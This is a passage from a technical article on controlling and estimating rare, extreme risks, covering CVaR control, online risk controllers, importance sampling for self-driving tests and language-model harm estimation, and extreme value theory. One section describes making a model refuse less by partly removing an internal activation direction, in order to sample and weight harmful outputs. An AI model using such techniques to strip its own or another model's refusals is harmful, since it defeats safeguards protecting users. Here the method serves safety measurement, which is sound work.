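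Most of this cost would remain even if the operator knew the risk exactly, but lack of data probably adds to it. Realised CVaR was about 1.6 at the two lower β levels but only 1.3 at β = 0.99, where the method gives the imaginary worst case ten times as much weight as at β = 0.9.

The battery guarantee also assumes a maximum possible loss, which Yeh and colleagues set at 100λ because no loss in their training and validation data had exceeded that. An unprecedented price spike could cause a larger loss, and operators who control CVaR worry about just such events.

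### When more caution can do more harm

All the conformal guarantees so far assume that more caution never increases a loss, which isn't always true. For example, a medical chatbot that refuses to answer a question about an overdose may do more harm than one that answers imperfectly.

Without this assumption, the guarantee of conformal risk control can fail. Suppose there are 100 risky settings, each of which fails on 20% of cases independently of the others, plus a safe setting that never fails. The target is an expected loss of 10%, and we have nine calibration cases. A setting passes if it has no failures in all nine, and each risky setting has a probability of 0.8⁹, or about 13%, of passing. At least one of the 100 is almost certain to pass by luck, so the procedure almost never chooses the safe setting. The expected loss is therefore about 20%, twice the target.

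*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) bounds how far the expected loss can exceed its target α when there are m settings to choose from and at least the most cautious one meets the target. For n independent cases with losses between 0 and B, the excess is at most roughly B√(ln(2m)/(2n)). With 100 settings and B = 1, the full formula gives a bound of 0.056 for 1,000 cases and 0.018 for 10,000. A developer can compensate by lowering the target by that amount, provided the most cautious setting also meets the lower target.

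They also prove that the rule itself can really produce an excess that grows as √(ln m/n), though this doesn't rule out better rules.

This correction requires much more data for tail risk. For 99% CVaR with c = 0, the transformed losses can be as large as 100, so the excess is 100 times as large. Keeping it to 0.05 would take about 12.7 million cases. Learn Then Test needs only about 7,600 clean cases for 100 settings and a target of 0.1, so most of those millions come from using an inequality that depends on the largest possible loss but not on how rarely losses occur. Aldirawi and colleagues also derive corrections that use the observed variance, which should considerably reduce the data needed here.

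Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gets a smaller correction by asking how much the chosen setting changes when we remove one calibration case. For losses that change smoothly with λ, and an average loss that crosses α steeply and doesn't come close to it again, the excess is at most:

(fastest change in any single loss) / (slope of the average loss at α × (n + 1))

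The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with roughly 1/√n for general losses. Rare failures fit the conditions for this bound poorly. An all-or-nothing loss isn't smooth, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at its breaking point. Even if we smoothed the jumps, few cases would be near their breaking points at any given λ, so the average loss would change slowly with λ and the bound would be large.

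CVaR does help here in one way, by ignoring differences among small losses. In the battery problem, making trades larger raises some losses and lowers others, because some trades lose money and others make money. Yeh and colleagues prove that their method still works if c is at least as large as any loss at the most cautious setting. A loss that falls as λ rises then never exceeds c, so it has no effect on the transformed losses. This result covers the battery problem because not trading, the most cautious setting, loses nothing. It doesn't help the medical chatbot if refusing to answer can cause a loss above the target.

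## Can tail risk be controlled as data arrive and conditions change?

The procedures in the previous section choose λ once and assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data. That assumption is unrealistic for a stock portfolio in a financial crisis, or for a chatbot whose users keep finding new ways around its filter. An alternative is to keep adjusting λ while the system is in use.

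The problem then runs in rounds in which we choose λ, the system acts, and we learn the loss. The losses don't have to follow a stable distribution. They could even come from an opponent who sees each λ before choosing the loss, as long as every loss stays within known limits.

When conditions change as data arrive, a method can guarantee that after T rounds, the average or CVaR of the losses so far will be close to or below the target α. It can't guarantee much about the next loss. The realised CVaR is the average of the worst fraction 1−β of those T losses.

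### Adjusting λ after each loss

To control the average, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, change λ after every round:

new λ = old λ + η × (α − loss)

With α = 0.1 and a step size of η = 0.05, a loss of 1 lowers λ by 0.045, which makes the system more cautious, and a round with no loss raises λ by 0.005.

The proof adds up these changes. After T rounds, the total fall in λ equals η times the sum of each round's loss minus α. So if λ can't fall far, the losses can't have exceeded the target by much. Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and the system refuses every request when λ is below 0, so it does no harm. Once below 0, λ can only rise, so it can go at most one step below 0, to −0.045. The total fall is then at most 0.545, so the average loss exceeds α by at most 0.545/(0.05T), or 10.9/T, which is about 0.011 after 1,000 rounds.

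This excess shrinks in proportion to 1/T, however the losses vary. The system still needs a reliably safe setting, but Lekeufack and colleagues allow that setting to take several rounds to work, since a robot can't change course instantly.

The same rule doesn't control CVaR, because it responds only to the total loss. Suppose one system has a loss of 0.1 in each of 100 rounds, while another has a loss of 1 in ten rounds and none in the other 90. Both have an average loss of 0.1, so both end with the same λ. But the 90% CVaR is 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. How much a loss adds to CVaR depends on its rank among all the losses, including those still to come.

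### Learning the threshold as well

The 2026 algorithm of Chen and colleagues gets around this by replacing each loss with the transformed loss from the previous section, which they call a surrogate loss:

c + (loss − c)₊ / (1−β)

If c were the VaR of the whole record, the surrogate losses would average exactly the realised CVaR, and the simple rule could control it. Since nobody knows the VaR of an unfinished record, the algorithm learns c along the way. Each round has four steps:

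1. The system acts at the current λ and we learn the loss.
2. We compute the surrogate loss with the current c.
3. The outer update lowers λ by η times the surrogate loss minus α.
4. The inner update picks the next c. This is the value that would have given the lowest total surrogate loss so far, with a penalty for being far from the middle of the range of possible losses.

The penalty keeps c from jumping around early on. It grows more slowly than the total surrogate loss, so the record eventually outweighs it.

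Suppose β = 0.85, α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, losses lie between 0 and 1, and λ starts at 0.5. The algorithm also starts c at 0.5. If the first loss is 0.8, it exceeds c by 0.3. Dividing that by 1 − β = 0.15 gives 2, and adding c gives a surrogate loss of 2.5. The outer update lowers λ by 0.05 × (2.5 − 0.1) = 0.12, to 0.38, and the inner update raises c to 0.8.

If the next round is harmless, the surrogate loss is still 0.8, because c counts even when the loss is 0, so λ falls again, to 0.345. If the harmless rounds continue, c drifts down, but λ keeps falling for 13 of them, to about 0.13, before c drops below 0.1 and λ starts to recover. Under the simple rule, λ always rises after a harmless round, but here it can keep falling even when the system refuses everything. Much of the proof shows that λ cannot fall forever.

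### Regret

Regret is a standard measure in online learning, the study of algorithms that decide one round at a time. It is the algorithm's total loss minus the total that the best single fixed choice would have given, judged with hindsight. In this case the choice is c and the loss is the surrogate loss. By the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, the best fixed c makes the average surrogate loss equal to the realised CVaR, so:

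average surrogate loss = realised CVaR + regret/T

The outer update keeps the left-hand side near α. We can conclude that CVaR is also near α only if regret is small compared with T.

Regret can be negative, which is dangerous because the surrogate losses then underestimate the tail risk. Suppose the loss is 0 for 500 rounds and then 1 for 500 rounds, so the realised 85% CVaR is 1. If c were 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, the surrogate losses would average only 0.5, half the realised CVaR. Chen and colleagues prove that their inner update can't underestimate by this much over many rounds, because its regret stays between about −¼ and +¾ of (β/(1−β))√T when β is at least 0.5.

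### The guarantee and its constants

Putting the two updates together, Chen and colleagues prove that after T rounds:

realised CVaR ≤ α + C/√T

The constant C depends on β, the target, the step size and the ranges of λ and the losses, but not on how the losses behave. The excess falls more slowly than the 1/T rate for expected loss, so halving it takes four times as many rounds instead of twice as many.

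For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem on the outer update says that the average surrogate loss exceeds α by at most about C₁/√T, plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. For β of at least 0.5, the leading constant is:

C₁ = (β/(1−β)) × (3/4 + 1/(4(1−β)))

This is about 13.7 at β = 0.85 and 2,549 at β = 0.99. Going from the surrogate loss to CVaR adds 1.4 to the first figure and 25 to the second, because regret can be negative.

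CVaR can't exceed 1, so with a target of 0.1, the guarantee adds no information until the excess it allows falls below 0.9. At β = 0.99, that takes about 8 million rounds.

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Whatever algorithm chooses c, some sequence of losses gives it an expected regret of at least about 0.4 × √(β/(1−β)) × √T. This grows much more slowly with β than their guarantee does:

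| Quantity | Multiple of √T at β = 0.85 | Multiple of √T at β = 0.99 | Rounds until it averages 0.1 per round at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on regret, any algorithm | 0.95 | 4.0 | 1,600 |
| Upper bound on regret, their inner update | 4.25 | 74 | 550,000 |
| Bound on total excess surrogate loss (C₁) | 13.7 | 2,549 | 650 million |

The paper's appendix shows that an algorithm given T in advance can match the lower bound on regret. So at β = 0.99, most of the gap between 1,600 rounds and 650 million comes from the particular algorithm and its proof.

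### Is rarity the reason for the slower rate?

Chen and colleagues call the slower rate a "price of nonlinearity" and say it reflects the "statistical and algorithmic cost of learning and controlling tail risk from rare events". Their explanation combines two separable effects.

The square root in the regret bound comes from having to learn the threshold c, not from the rarity of bad outcomes. We have to learn c because CVaR is nonlinear, so the right threshold depends on the whole record. At β = 0.5, CVaR is the average of the worse half of all outcomes, which are not rare, yet the lower bound on regret is still about 0.4√T. If we instead control the expected loss of a system that fails only once in a million rounds, the excess still shrinks as 1/T.

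The rarity of tail events affects the constants in the regret bounds. The lower bound on average regret falls below ε only when T is at least about β/(2π(1−β)ε²), which grows as the tail fraction shrinks, in almost the same way as the sample sizes for estimating CVaR. *Risk-Averse No-Regret Learning in Online Convex Games* (2022) finds a similar pattern for several players who each try to keep their own CVaR low and see only the losses from the actions they take. A smaller tail fraction raises the bound on regret because samples from the tail are harder to get, but the power of T stays the same. Going from the worst 15% to the worst 1% multiplies that bound by about 3.9.

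Part of the large constant in the guarantee also reflects how long early failures keep CVaR high. If a system fails in its first ten rounds and never again, its realised 99% CVaR stays at 1 until round 1,000, because the ten failures fill the worst 1% of the record. It doesn't fall to 0.1 until round 10,000.

### Does the lower bound limit control?

A lower bound on regret doesn't prove that control has to be slow. Positive regret means that the realised CVaR is lower than the average surrogate loss, so when the outer update holds that average at α, the CVaR is below α and control is stricter than necessary. The hard sequence in the proof also leaves little to control, because its losses of 1 occur at random with probability 1−β for any λ within its normal range.

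A simpler controller makes the difference clear. Fix c at 0 and update only λ, so that the surrogate loss is just the loss divided by 1−β. The adding-up argument for expected loss applies again, and every fixed c gives an upper bound on CVaR. The realised CVaR therefore exceeds α by at most:

(λ₁/η + 1/(1−β) − α) / T

where λ₁ is the starting value of λ. With λ₁ = 0.5, η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, this is 16.6/T at β = 0.85 and 110/T at β = 0.99. The excess falls to 0.1 after about 1,100 rounds at β = 0.99, compared with 650 million from the leading term above.

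This controller can be much stricter than necessary when small losses are common. If every round has the same loss, CVaR equals that loss, but at β = 0.99 the controller holds it to 0.001 when the target is 0.1. When failures are all or nothing, the controller is no stricter than necessary, because a record that meets the target has failures in fewer than 1−β of the rounds, so its VaR is 0 and c = 0 is the right threshold. CVaR control can therefore avoid the √T penalty altogether when failures are rare and all or nothing.

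Other work had already distinguished regret from control in the related problem of online conformal prediction, where an algorithm issues a set of possible answers in each round and the sets should contain the true answer in, say, 90% of rounds. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows that low regret guarantees the right frequency when the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the algorithm ignores the details of each case, but not when an opponent picks the cases. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) gives simple examples showing that neither low regret nor the right frequency guarantees the other. If every true value is 0 and the thresholds approach 0 from above, regret per round shrinks to zero even though the threshold is too high every time.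 If the thresholds instead alternate between 1 and −1, they are too high exactly half the time, as a median should be, but regret keeps growing.

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives a still cruder example, a rule that ignores the data and predicts the widest possible range in 90% of rounds and the narrowest in the other 10%. Its coverage frequency is within order 1/T of the target, but its regret can grow in proportion to T. The example is meant to justify using regret to rule out silly rules, which is also a fair defence of Chen and colleagues' approach. Their learned threshold is meant to provide control without needless caution, which a fixed c can't offer for every kind of loss.

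### Is the faster rate always better?

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that a 1/T rate has a drawback. An ideal prediction rule, based on the true distribution and set to miss 10% of the time, would miss about 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds, but chance would typically move that count by about 30. A controller that has to keep the long-run frequency closer to 10% than chance allows must be too lax after good luck and too strict after bad luck.

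For independent draws from one distribution, keeping the frequency of misses within order 1/√T of its target provably adds nothing to the rate at which errors from learning accumulate. An algorithm that achieves this follows an ordinary conformal method and overrides it only when the constraint is about to fail. Keeping the frequency within order 1/T forces any algorithm to disagree with the ideal rule in a fixed share of rounds. These results are about counting misses rather than CVaR, but they suggest that accepting a 1/√T rate may sacrifice little when conditions are stable.

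The controller with c = 0 can swing widely for the same reason. At β = 0.99 and η = 0.05, a single failure lowers λ by 5, although the useful settings lie between 0 and 1. Each harmless round raises λ by only 0.005, so the system refuses everything for about 900 rounds, which makes it nearly useless even though it meets its target. With η = 0.001, a failure lowers λ by only 0.1, but the bound on the excess rises from 110/T to 600/T. The 600/T bound is still far better than the guarantee for the learned threshold, whose surrogate losses can also reach 100 and cause the same swings.

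### Toxic text and stock portfolios

Chen and colleagues tested their algorithm on a toxicity filter for the small language model Llama 3.2-3B, with a target of α = 0.1. As in their 2025 experiment, they used the automatic classifier Detoxify instead of human raters.

The experiment used three streams of responses. In the first, the mix stayed the same. The second gradually shifted toward more toxic responses from each prompt's candidates, and the third added sudden jumps in both directions. At the most extreme setting, the selected response was on average about five-sixths of the way up the toxicity ranking.

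In all three streams, the realised CVaR settled near the target, though more slowly and less smoothly when the mix changed. The cut-off λ stayed fairly steady in the first stream and fell substantially in the other two. The fixed cut-off used for comparison was the over-cautious one from the first section, set with the L-statistic method.

This shows that adaptation can recover some usefulness, but not that it can prevent harm, because the fixed filter was never too lax, even as the responses became more toxic. The "adversarial" streams also followed a schedule, whereas a determined user would react to the filter.

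The second experiment divided a portfolio between the S&P 500 share index and 10-year US Treasury bonds, with a share λ in stocks. The target was 0.01, which at β = 0.85 means that losses on the worst 15% of days should average no more than about 1%. From 1991 to 2025, the CVaR over the latest 180 days stayed close to the target, rising modestly around the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the market turbulence that began in 2020. The algorithm cut the share in stocks each time. When the share was instead fixed at a level chosen to meet the target over the first 1,000 days, tail risk varied widely.

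This is better evidence for adaptation, because the data are real and the fixed portfolio became too risky in crises. The results for shorter periods are less clear. For 1991–2001, the fixed portfolio's tail risk was substantially below the target according to the main text, but eventually exceeded it according to the appendix.

The theorem does little to explain the portfolio results. Even with about 8,800 trading days, and assuming daily returns stay within 15% in either direction, the leading term allows an excess of about 4.4 percentage points over the 1% target. The proof also assumes that the loss drops to its minimum whenever λ falls below its range. A filter that refuses everything meets this assumption, but a portfolio with no stocks doesn't, because it still loses money when bond prices fall.

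Neither experiment tested rare events. Chen and colleagues used values of β from 0.75 to 0.9, so the smallest tail was the worst 10% of outcomes. Convergence was slightly slower at higher values of β, as expected from the constants. But the constant is only about 29 at β = 0.9, compared with 2,549 at β = 0.99.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A guarantee about realised CVaR concerns losses that have already occurred. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge this "retrospective flavor" in their own method. With a target of 0.1 for 99% CVaR, 10,000 rounds can include ten failures with a loss of 1 and still meet the target, even if all ten occur in a row at the end.

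The simple rule for average loss can behave like this. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, 1,000 harmless rounds raise λ from 0.5 to 5.5. If conditions then worsen and every round has a loss of 1, the filter blocks nothing until 100 failures have brought λ back down to 1. The average loss is still only 0.09, so the guarantee holds throughout. Capping λ at 1 prevents this build-up without weakening the upper bound, and anyone who uses such a rule for safety should probably add the cap.

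Even with a cap, the guarantee doesn't cover any particular round. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, make this criticism of long-run frequencies and instead measure how far a method is from its target in each round, given the data so far. They assume independent cases whose distribution may drift or change abruptly, and their algorithm updates its calibration data when it detects a change. This is of limited help when failures are rare, because a rise from one failure in 10,000 rounds to one in 1,000 is hard to detect within the next few hundred rounds.

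These controllers also loosen the system until losses appear. At the target above, a million rounds could include 1,000 failures with the maximum loss. That many failures may be acceptable if they are rude replies or bad trading days, but not if each one kills someone.

The losses must also have a known range, and the excess grows in proportion to it. If the largest possible loss is 1,000 instead of 1, reaching the same absolute excess takes a million times as many rounds under a 1/√T guarantee, or 1,000 times as many under a 1/T guarantee.

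Finally, feedback has to arrive promptly. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, describe delays when medical outcomes emerge only at a follow-up visit or answers wait for slow human checking. For average loss, they show that delays of up to d rounds add about d/T to the bound, which is only 0.001 when d = 100 and T = 100,000. But the controller with c = 0 divides losses by the tail fraction, so the same delay adds 0.1 to the bound on 99% CVaR, as much as the target.

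Some feedback may never arrive, because following up every case costs too much. If a developer can track only one pending case at a time, the bound that Wang and Simeone prove for average loss shrinks more slowly, in proportion to √(d/T) instead of d/T. Late feedback may also describe conditions that no longer hold, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) argues that how useful the feedback still is matters more than how late it arrives. The toxicity experiment avoided these problems because Detoxify could score every response immediately, whereas human raters would have taken much longer.

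## Can testing be made to produce rare failures more often?

The controllers in the previous section learn from failures as they happen in use. Before release, a tester can instead choose the test conditions and make failures far more common than they will be in practice. Importance sampling turns the results of such a test into an estimate of the real failure rate. The tester draws cases from a distribution in which failures are common, then multiplies each loss by a weight:

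weight = probability of the case in real use / probability of drawing it in the test

If the test makes a case 1,000 times as common as it is in real use, its loss gets a weight of 1/1,000. On average, the weighted losses then equal the true expected loss, provided the test can draw every case that could cause a loss.

### A one-in-a-million failure

Suppose a system fails only when six independent faults occur together, and each fault has a probability of 0.1 in any trial. The failure probability p is then 10⁻⁶, and plain sampling needs about 100 million trials for a typical error of 10%. If the tester raises the probability of each fault to 0.5, one trial in 64 fails. Each failure is weighted by (0.1/0.5)⁶, or 0.000064, and about 6,300 trials give the same precision.

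| Probability of each fault in the test | Share of trials that fail | Weight of a failure | Weight of a trial with no faults | Trials for a typical error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (plain sampling) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 100 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 64 | 0.000064 | 34 | 6,300 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 0.0000019 | 531,441 | 88 |

If the tester forced all six faults in every trial, every trial would fail and carry a weight of exactly one in a million, so a single trial would give the right answer. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) describe the general version of this ideal in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. The ideal sampler draws only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities, but they point out that nobody can build it without already knowing p. We could build it in the example only because we knew exactly what makes the system fail.

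### The largest weight

Suppose the system also has an unknown bug that causes a failure in one in a million of the trials with no faults. The true failure rate is then about 1.5 in a million. If the test gives each fault a probability of 0.5, only one trial in 64 has no faults, so the bug appears once in 64 million trials. A test of 6,300 trials has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. Almost every such test will give an estimate of about 1 in a million, with an apparent error of 10%, and miss a third of the risk. In the rare test that does include the bug, the failed trial has a weight of 34 and adds about 0.005 to the estimate, which is more than 3,000 times the true failure rate.

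For importance sampling in general:

relative error ≤ √(average weight of a failure / (np))

The average is over failures as they occur in real use. It is 0.000064 without the bug, which explains the saving, but about 12 with the bug, so this sampler then needs about 12 times as many trials as plain sampling.

A guarantee takes more trials when the largest weight is large, just as it does when the largest possible loss is large. If no loss exceeds B and no weight exceeds W, a weighted loss can be as large as WB, so the number of clean trials needed rises in proportion to W. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, plain sampling needs 3 million clean trials. The sampler with a largest weight of 34 needs 102 million if we know nothing about where the failures lie.

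Weights always average 1 over the cases drawn, so the largest weight can't be below 1. Therefore, no sampler can give a guarantee from fewer trials than plain sampling needs unless it uses some knowledge of where failures lie.

Drawing half the trials from the real distribution is a sensible precaution. No weight can then exceed 2, and the guarantee requires at most twice as many trials as plain sampling, even if the tester guesses wrong about the failures.

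### The curse of rarity

A tester who doesn't know where failures occur has to find out, which is hard in driving for two reasons that make each other worse.

The first is the number of variables. A drive through a city involves many road users, each with a position, a speed and a series of decisions, and weights multiply across all of them. Suppose the tester in the example doesn't know which faults matter and also raises 20 irrelevant ones from 0.1 to 0.5. Each irrelevant fault multiplies the average weight of a failure by 1.64. Together, the 20 multiply it by about 20,000, which cancels the entire saving. Liu and Feng note that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most driving tests of this kind have covered only short scenes with few other vehicles.

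Deep learning is good at problems with many variables, so it could help find out which ones matter, but the rarity of critical cases makes it hard to train. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of data, how to adjust its parameters. If one case in a million is critical, nearly all the data add noise to that estimate and no useful information. Liu and Feng prove that discarding the uninformative cases would reduce the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of critical cases. Sampling critical cases more often could compensate for their rarity, but this is difficult when there are many variables.

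The proof assumes that the uninformative cases are as noisy as the critical ones, which Liu and Feng think is most plausible early in training. It also assumes that we can recognise the critical cases, which include near misses as well as crashes because the network has to learn from both. Discarding the uninformative cases removes noise but adds no failures, so someone still has to drive or simulate enough to encounter them.

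Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, worked on the recognition problem with data in which safe cases outnumbered critical ones by more than 10,000 to 1. They first filtered out the obviously safe cases, then trained a classifier on the harder ones, and then refined its predictions using only the runs that ended in a critical event. This produced fewer missed alarms and false alarms than the older methods they tried, but only on two simulated control tasks much simpler than city traffic: landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk.

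### Crashes in simulated traffic

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a 2 km stretch of a Californian motorway with six vehicles, one of them under test. The other five followed models of human driving trained on recordings of real traffic. To sample dangerous conditions more often, the researchers ran a batch of simulations, took the most dangerous 1% or so, shifted the sampling distribution towards those conditions and repeated. Under the final distribution, the other vehicles boxed in the car under test, and those behind it were about 20% faster.

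Importance sampling produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, but the saving is smaller if we count the simulations used to train the sampler. For the first driving system tested, 100,000 simulations gave an estimate of 20 dangerous events per million, with a standard error of 9 for importance sampling and 14 for plain sampling. Training the sampler took another 500,000. Using all 600,000 for plain sampling would have reduced its standard error to about 6, so plain sampling would have been better for that one estimate.

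The second system steered from camera images, which made each simulation about 15 times slower. This time the researchers trained the sampler on 20,000 simulations and tested with 50,000. The standard error was 1.8 per 100,000, compared with 4.6 for plain sampling with 50,000 simulations, so here the method saved effort even counting the simulations used for training.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, report much larger savings. In their simulations, the surrounding cars drive naturally nearly all the time, and only selected cars at selected moments make a hostile manoeuvre, with a learned probability. All other behaviour keeps a weight of 1, so weights don't multiply across every variable. They trained a network to decide when to intervene using only critical moments, discarding 99.3% of the steps in the data.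 A network trained on all the data made no progress.

On a two-lane motorway, plain sampling needed 190 million test runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while testing with trained surrounding cars needed about 91,000, a 2,100-fold reduction. The reduction was similar at a roundabout. Across all the experiments, which included a real car on test tracks surrounded by virtual traffic, the claimed reductions ranged from 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold. The 91,000 runs don't include training the surrounding cars, but the same cars also worked for a second driving system without retraining, so testers can use one round of training for several systems.

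Their sampler made crashes about 20,000 times as common but reduced the number of test runs needed by a factor of only about 2,000, because the crashes had unequal weights. A few crashes with large weights supplied much of the estimate, so the new method needed more crashes to reach the required precision. Based on the reported rates, it needed about 290, compared with about 30 for plain sampling.

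Another experiment in the same paper shows why a high crash rate is a poor measure of a sampler. Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding cars on data from the cars' own latest behaviour. Crashes rose steadily during training, but the resulting sampler underestimated the true crash rate. Without the plain-sampling result for comparison, a tester could easily have mistaken the extra crashes for progress.

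### Harmful outputs from language models

A language model is in one way easier to test than traffic. It chooses each token, a word or part of a word, according to a list of probabilities. Anyone with access to the model can therefore calculate how likely it was to write a given response, which makes the weights exact.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the same model. To make it, they find the direction in which the model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts, then partly remove that direction so that the model refuses less often. They then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe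 one.

A response can run to hundreds of tokens, so the weights could again become extreme. The researchers limit this by blending the two models' probabilities at each token and by switching to the original model after a chosen number of tokens. Blending alone gives little protection in the worst case, because an equal blend limits each token's weight to 2, which still allows a weight of 2¹⁰⁰ over 100 tokens. After the switch, each token has a weight of 1.

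Angell and colleagues tested five small models on 313 harmful requests and used an automatic judge to decide which responses were harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely response, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 attempts per request it gave at least one harmful response to 74%. Part of that rise could come from the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response for 63% of requests even if none were harmful. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

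Estimates from 1,000 samples of the unsafe version generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and gives the example of estimating a probability of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 plain samples would have only about a 5% chance of including even one harmful response.

The comparison can't verify the smallest estimates. It leaves out requests for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful response, so the lowest plain estimate it includes is 10⁻⁴, based on a single harmful response. Some of the importance-sampling estimates are far smaller, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4. That estimate could be right, or it could be too low because the unsafe version misses the kind of harmful response that the original model is most likely to give, as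 the sampler missed the bug. Plain sampling can't settle this, because 10,000 samples without a harmful response only limit the probability to about 3 in 10,000.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample rare outputs another way, by building a chain of responses. Each step cuts a response at a random point, regenerates the rest, and favours results that score higher on the property of interest. Their experiments measured readability, not harm, in a model that writes simple stories. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) compared this approach with its own method, giving the chain a budget of 128,000 responses per estimate. The chain used 1.38 times as much computation as a full estimate by the new method, but even the new method used a lot of computation for each event.

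### How many outputs before an unsafe one?

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025) predict how many responses a model will give to a new prompt before one is unsafe, without running the model on that prompt. If each response is unsafe with probability p, the first unsafe one arrives after 1/p responses on average, but 10% of the time it arrives within about 0.1/p. For p = 10⁻⁴, the average is 10,000 responses, but there is a 10% chance of an unsafe one within about the first 1,000.

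Their method trains a predictor on one set of prompts and corrects it on another. It then gives each new prompt a lower bound on when the first unsafe response will appear, and the bound holds for at least 90% of prompts. Like those of the risk-controlling procedures described earlier, this guarantee holds with probability 1−δ over the calibration data, apart from a margin that depends on the sample size.

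The developer can generate only a limited number of responses, so for many prompts the test will end before anything unsafe appears, just as a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive. Under this method, the developer therefore chooses at random how many responses to generate for each prompt. To check a prediction, the developer uses only the prompts whose tests ran long enough, and weights each by 1 divided by its test's chance of running that long.

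These weights can also become enormous. Suppose the budget allows an average of 100 responses per prompt, and the predictor expects a prompt to last at least 1,000. In the simplest version of the method, the chance of generating that many is about 1 in 23,000, so the weight is 23,000. The guarantee loosens by a margin of:

√((2W² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n)

where W is the largest weight and n the number of calibration prompts. With δ = 0.1, keeping the margin to 5 percentage points takes about 6,400 prompts if W is 1 and about 190,000 if W is 10. With a weight of 23,000 the guarantee is worthless for any realistic n.

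Davidov and colleagues therefore give each prompt a budget of responses that depends on its predicted risk, and cap the weights. On the same prompts as the toxicity-filter experiment, this gave more informative bounds and more reliable coverage than the simple version. Capping makes the method practical but rules out very long predictions, so the method can't show that a prompt is safe for millions of responses when the budget covers only hundreds.

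### Errors that more samples don't remove

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate under whatever distribution the tester chooses to represent real use. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased because it agrees on average with plain testing in their simulated natural traffic. The estimate could still be wrong for real roads if traffic there differs from the simulation.

Small errors in the assumed distribution can produce large errors in the estimated failure rate. If each of the six faults in the earlier example has a probability of 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.1, the true failure rate is 64 times the estimate. Running more trials makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

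Estimating the failure rate with a 10% error would take about 5,400 observations for each fault, far fewer than 100 million trials of the whole system. But this calculation also assumes that the faults are independent, and faults with a common cause, such as bad weather, tend to occur together. Checking how often all six coincide would require observing the one-in-a-million event itself.

For language models, the main unknown is how often users send each prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the tested model. Rewording one request to Llama-3.1-8B raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Exact weights for the responses therefore don't help without knowing which wording users will choose.

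The researchers used their estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen prompts, and the predictions were accurate. But they had split one set of rewrites at random, so the unseen prompts came from the same source as the measured ones. Real users might phrase things quite differently and change how they ask once they learn what works.

### Finding failures and measuring their frequency

Many safety tests don't weight their results. A red team, a group that tries to make a system fail, searches for bad cases however it can. If 50 of its 1,000 prompts make a model fail, the developer has 50 failures to fix, but the 5% isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use. The real rate could be one in a billion if ordinary users almost never send such prompts, or several per cent if they send them every day.

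Calculating a weight requires knowing how often the case occurs in real use and how likely the test was to draw it. A red team usually knows neither. O'Kelly and colleagues make the same criticism of simulations that search for any crash they can find, because such a search doesn't show how likely the crash is. A search that finds nothing is just as hard to interpret, since the searchers may have looked in the wrong places.

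Developers can sometimes use server logs to measure how often a particular prompt occurs. If it makes up one request in 10,000 and the model fails on it half the time, the overall failure rate is at least 1 in 20,000. This is only a lower bound, because other failures may remain undiscovered.

A search can also help with measurement if the tester adds a second stage. The tester uses the failures from the search to choose which conditions to make more common, then draws fresh cases, including some from ordinary use, from a distribution with known probabilities.

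## Can the unseen tail be inferred from milder events or prior knowledge?

Targeted testing works only when a tester can produce failures. Nobody can produce a record flood or a market crash on demand, so analysts extrapolate from milder past events or use knowledge from other sources.

### Extrapolating from large losses

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its main tool is a theorem from the 1970s about losses above a high threshold u. For many distributions, as u rises, the amount y by which a loss exceeds u comes to follow a generalised Pareto law:

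probability that a loss exceeds u + y, given that it exceeds u ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

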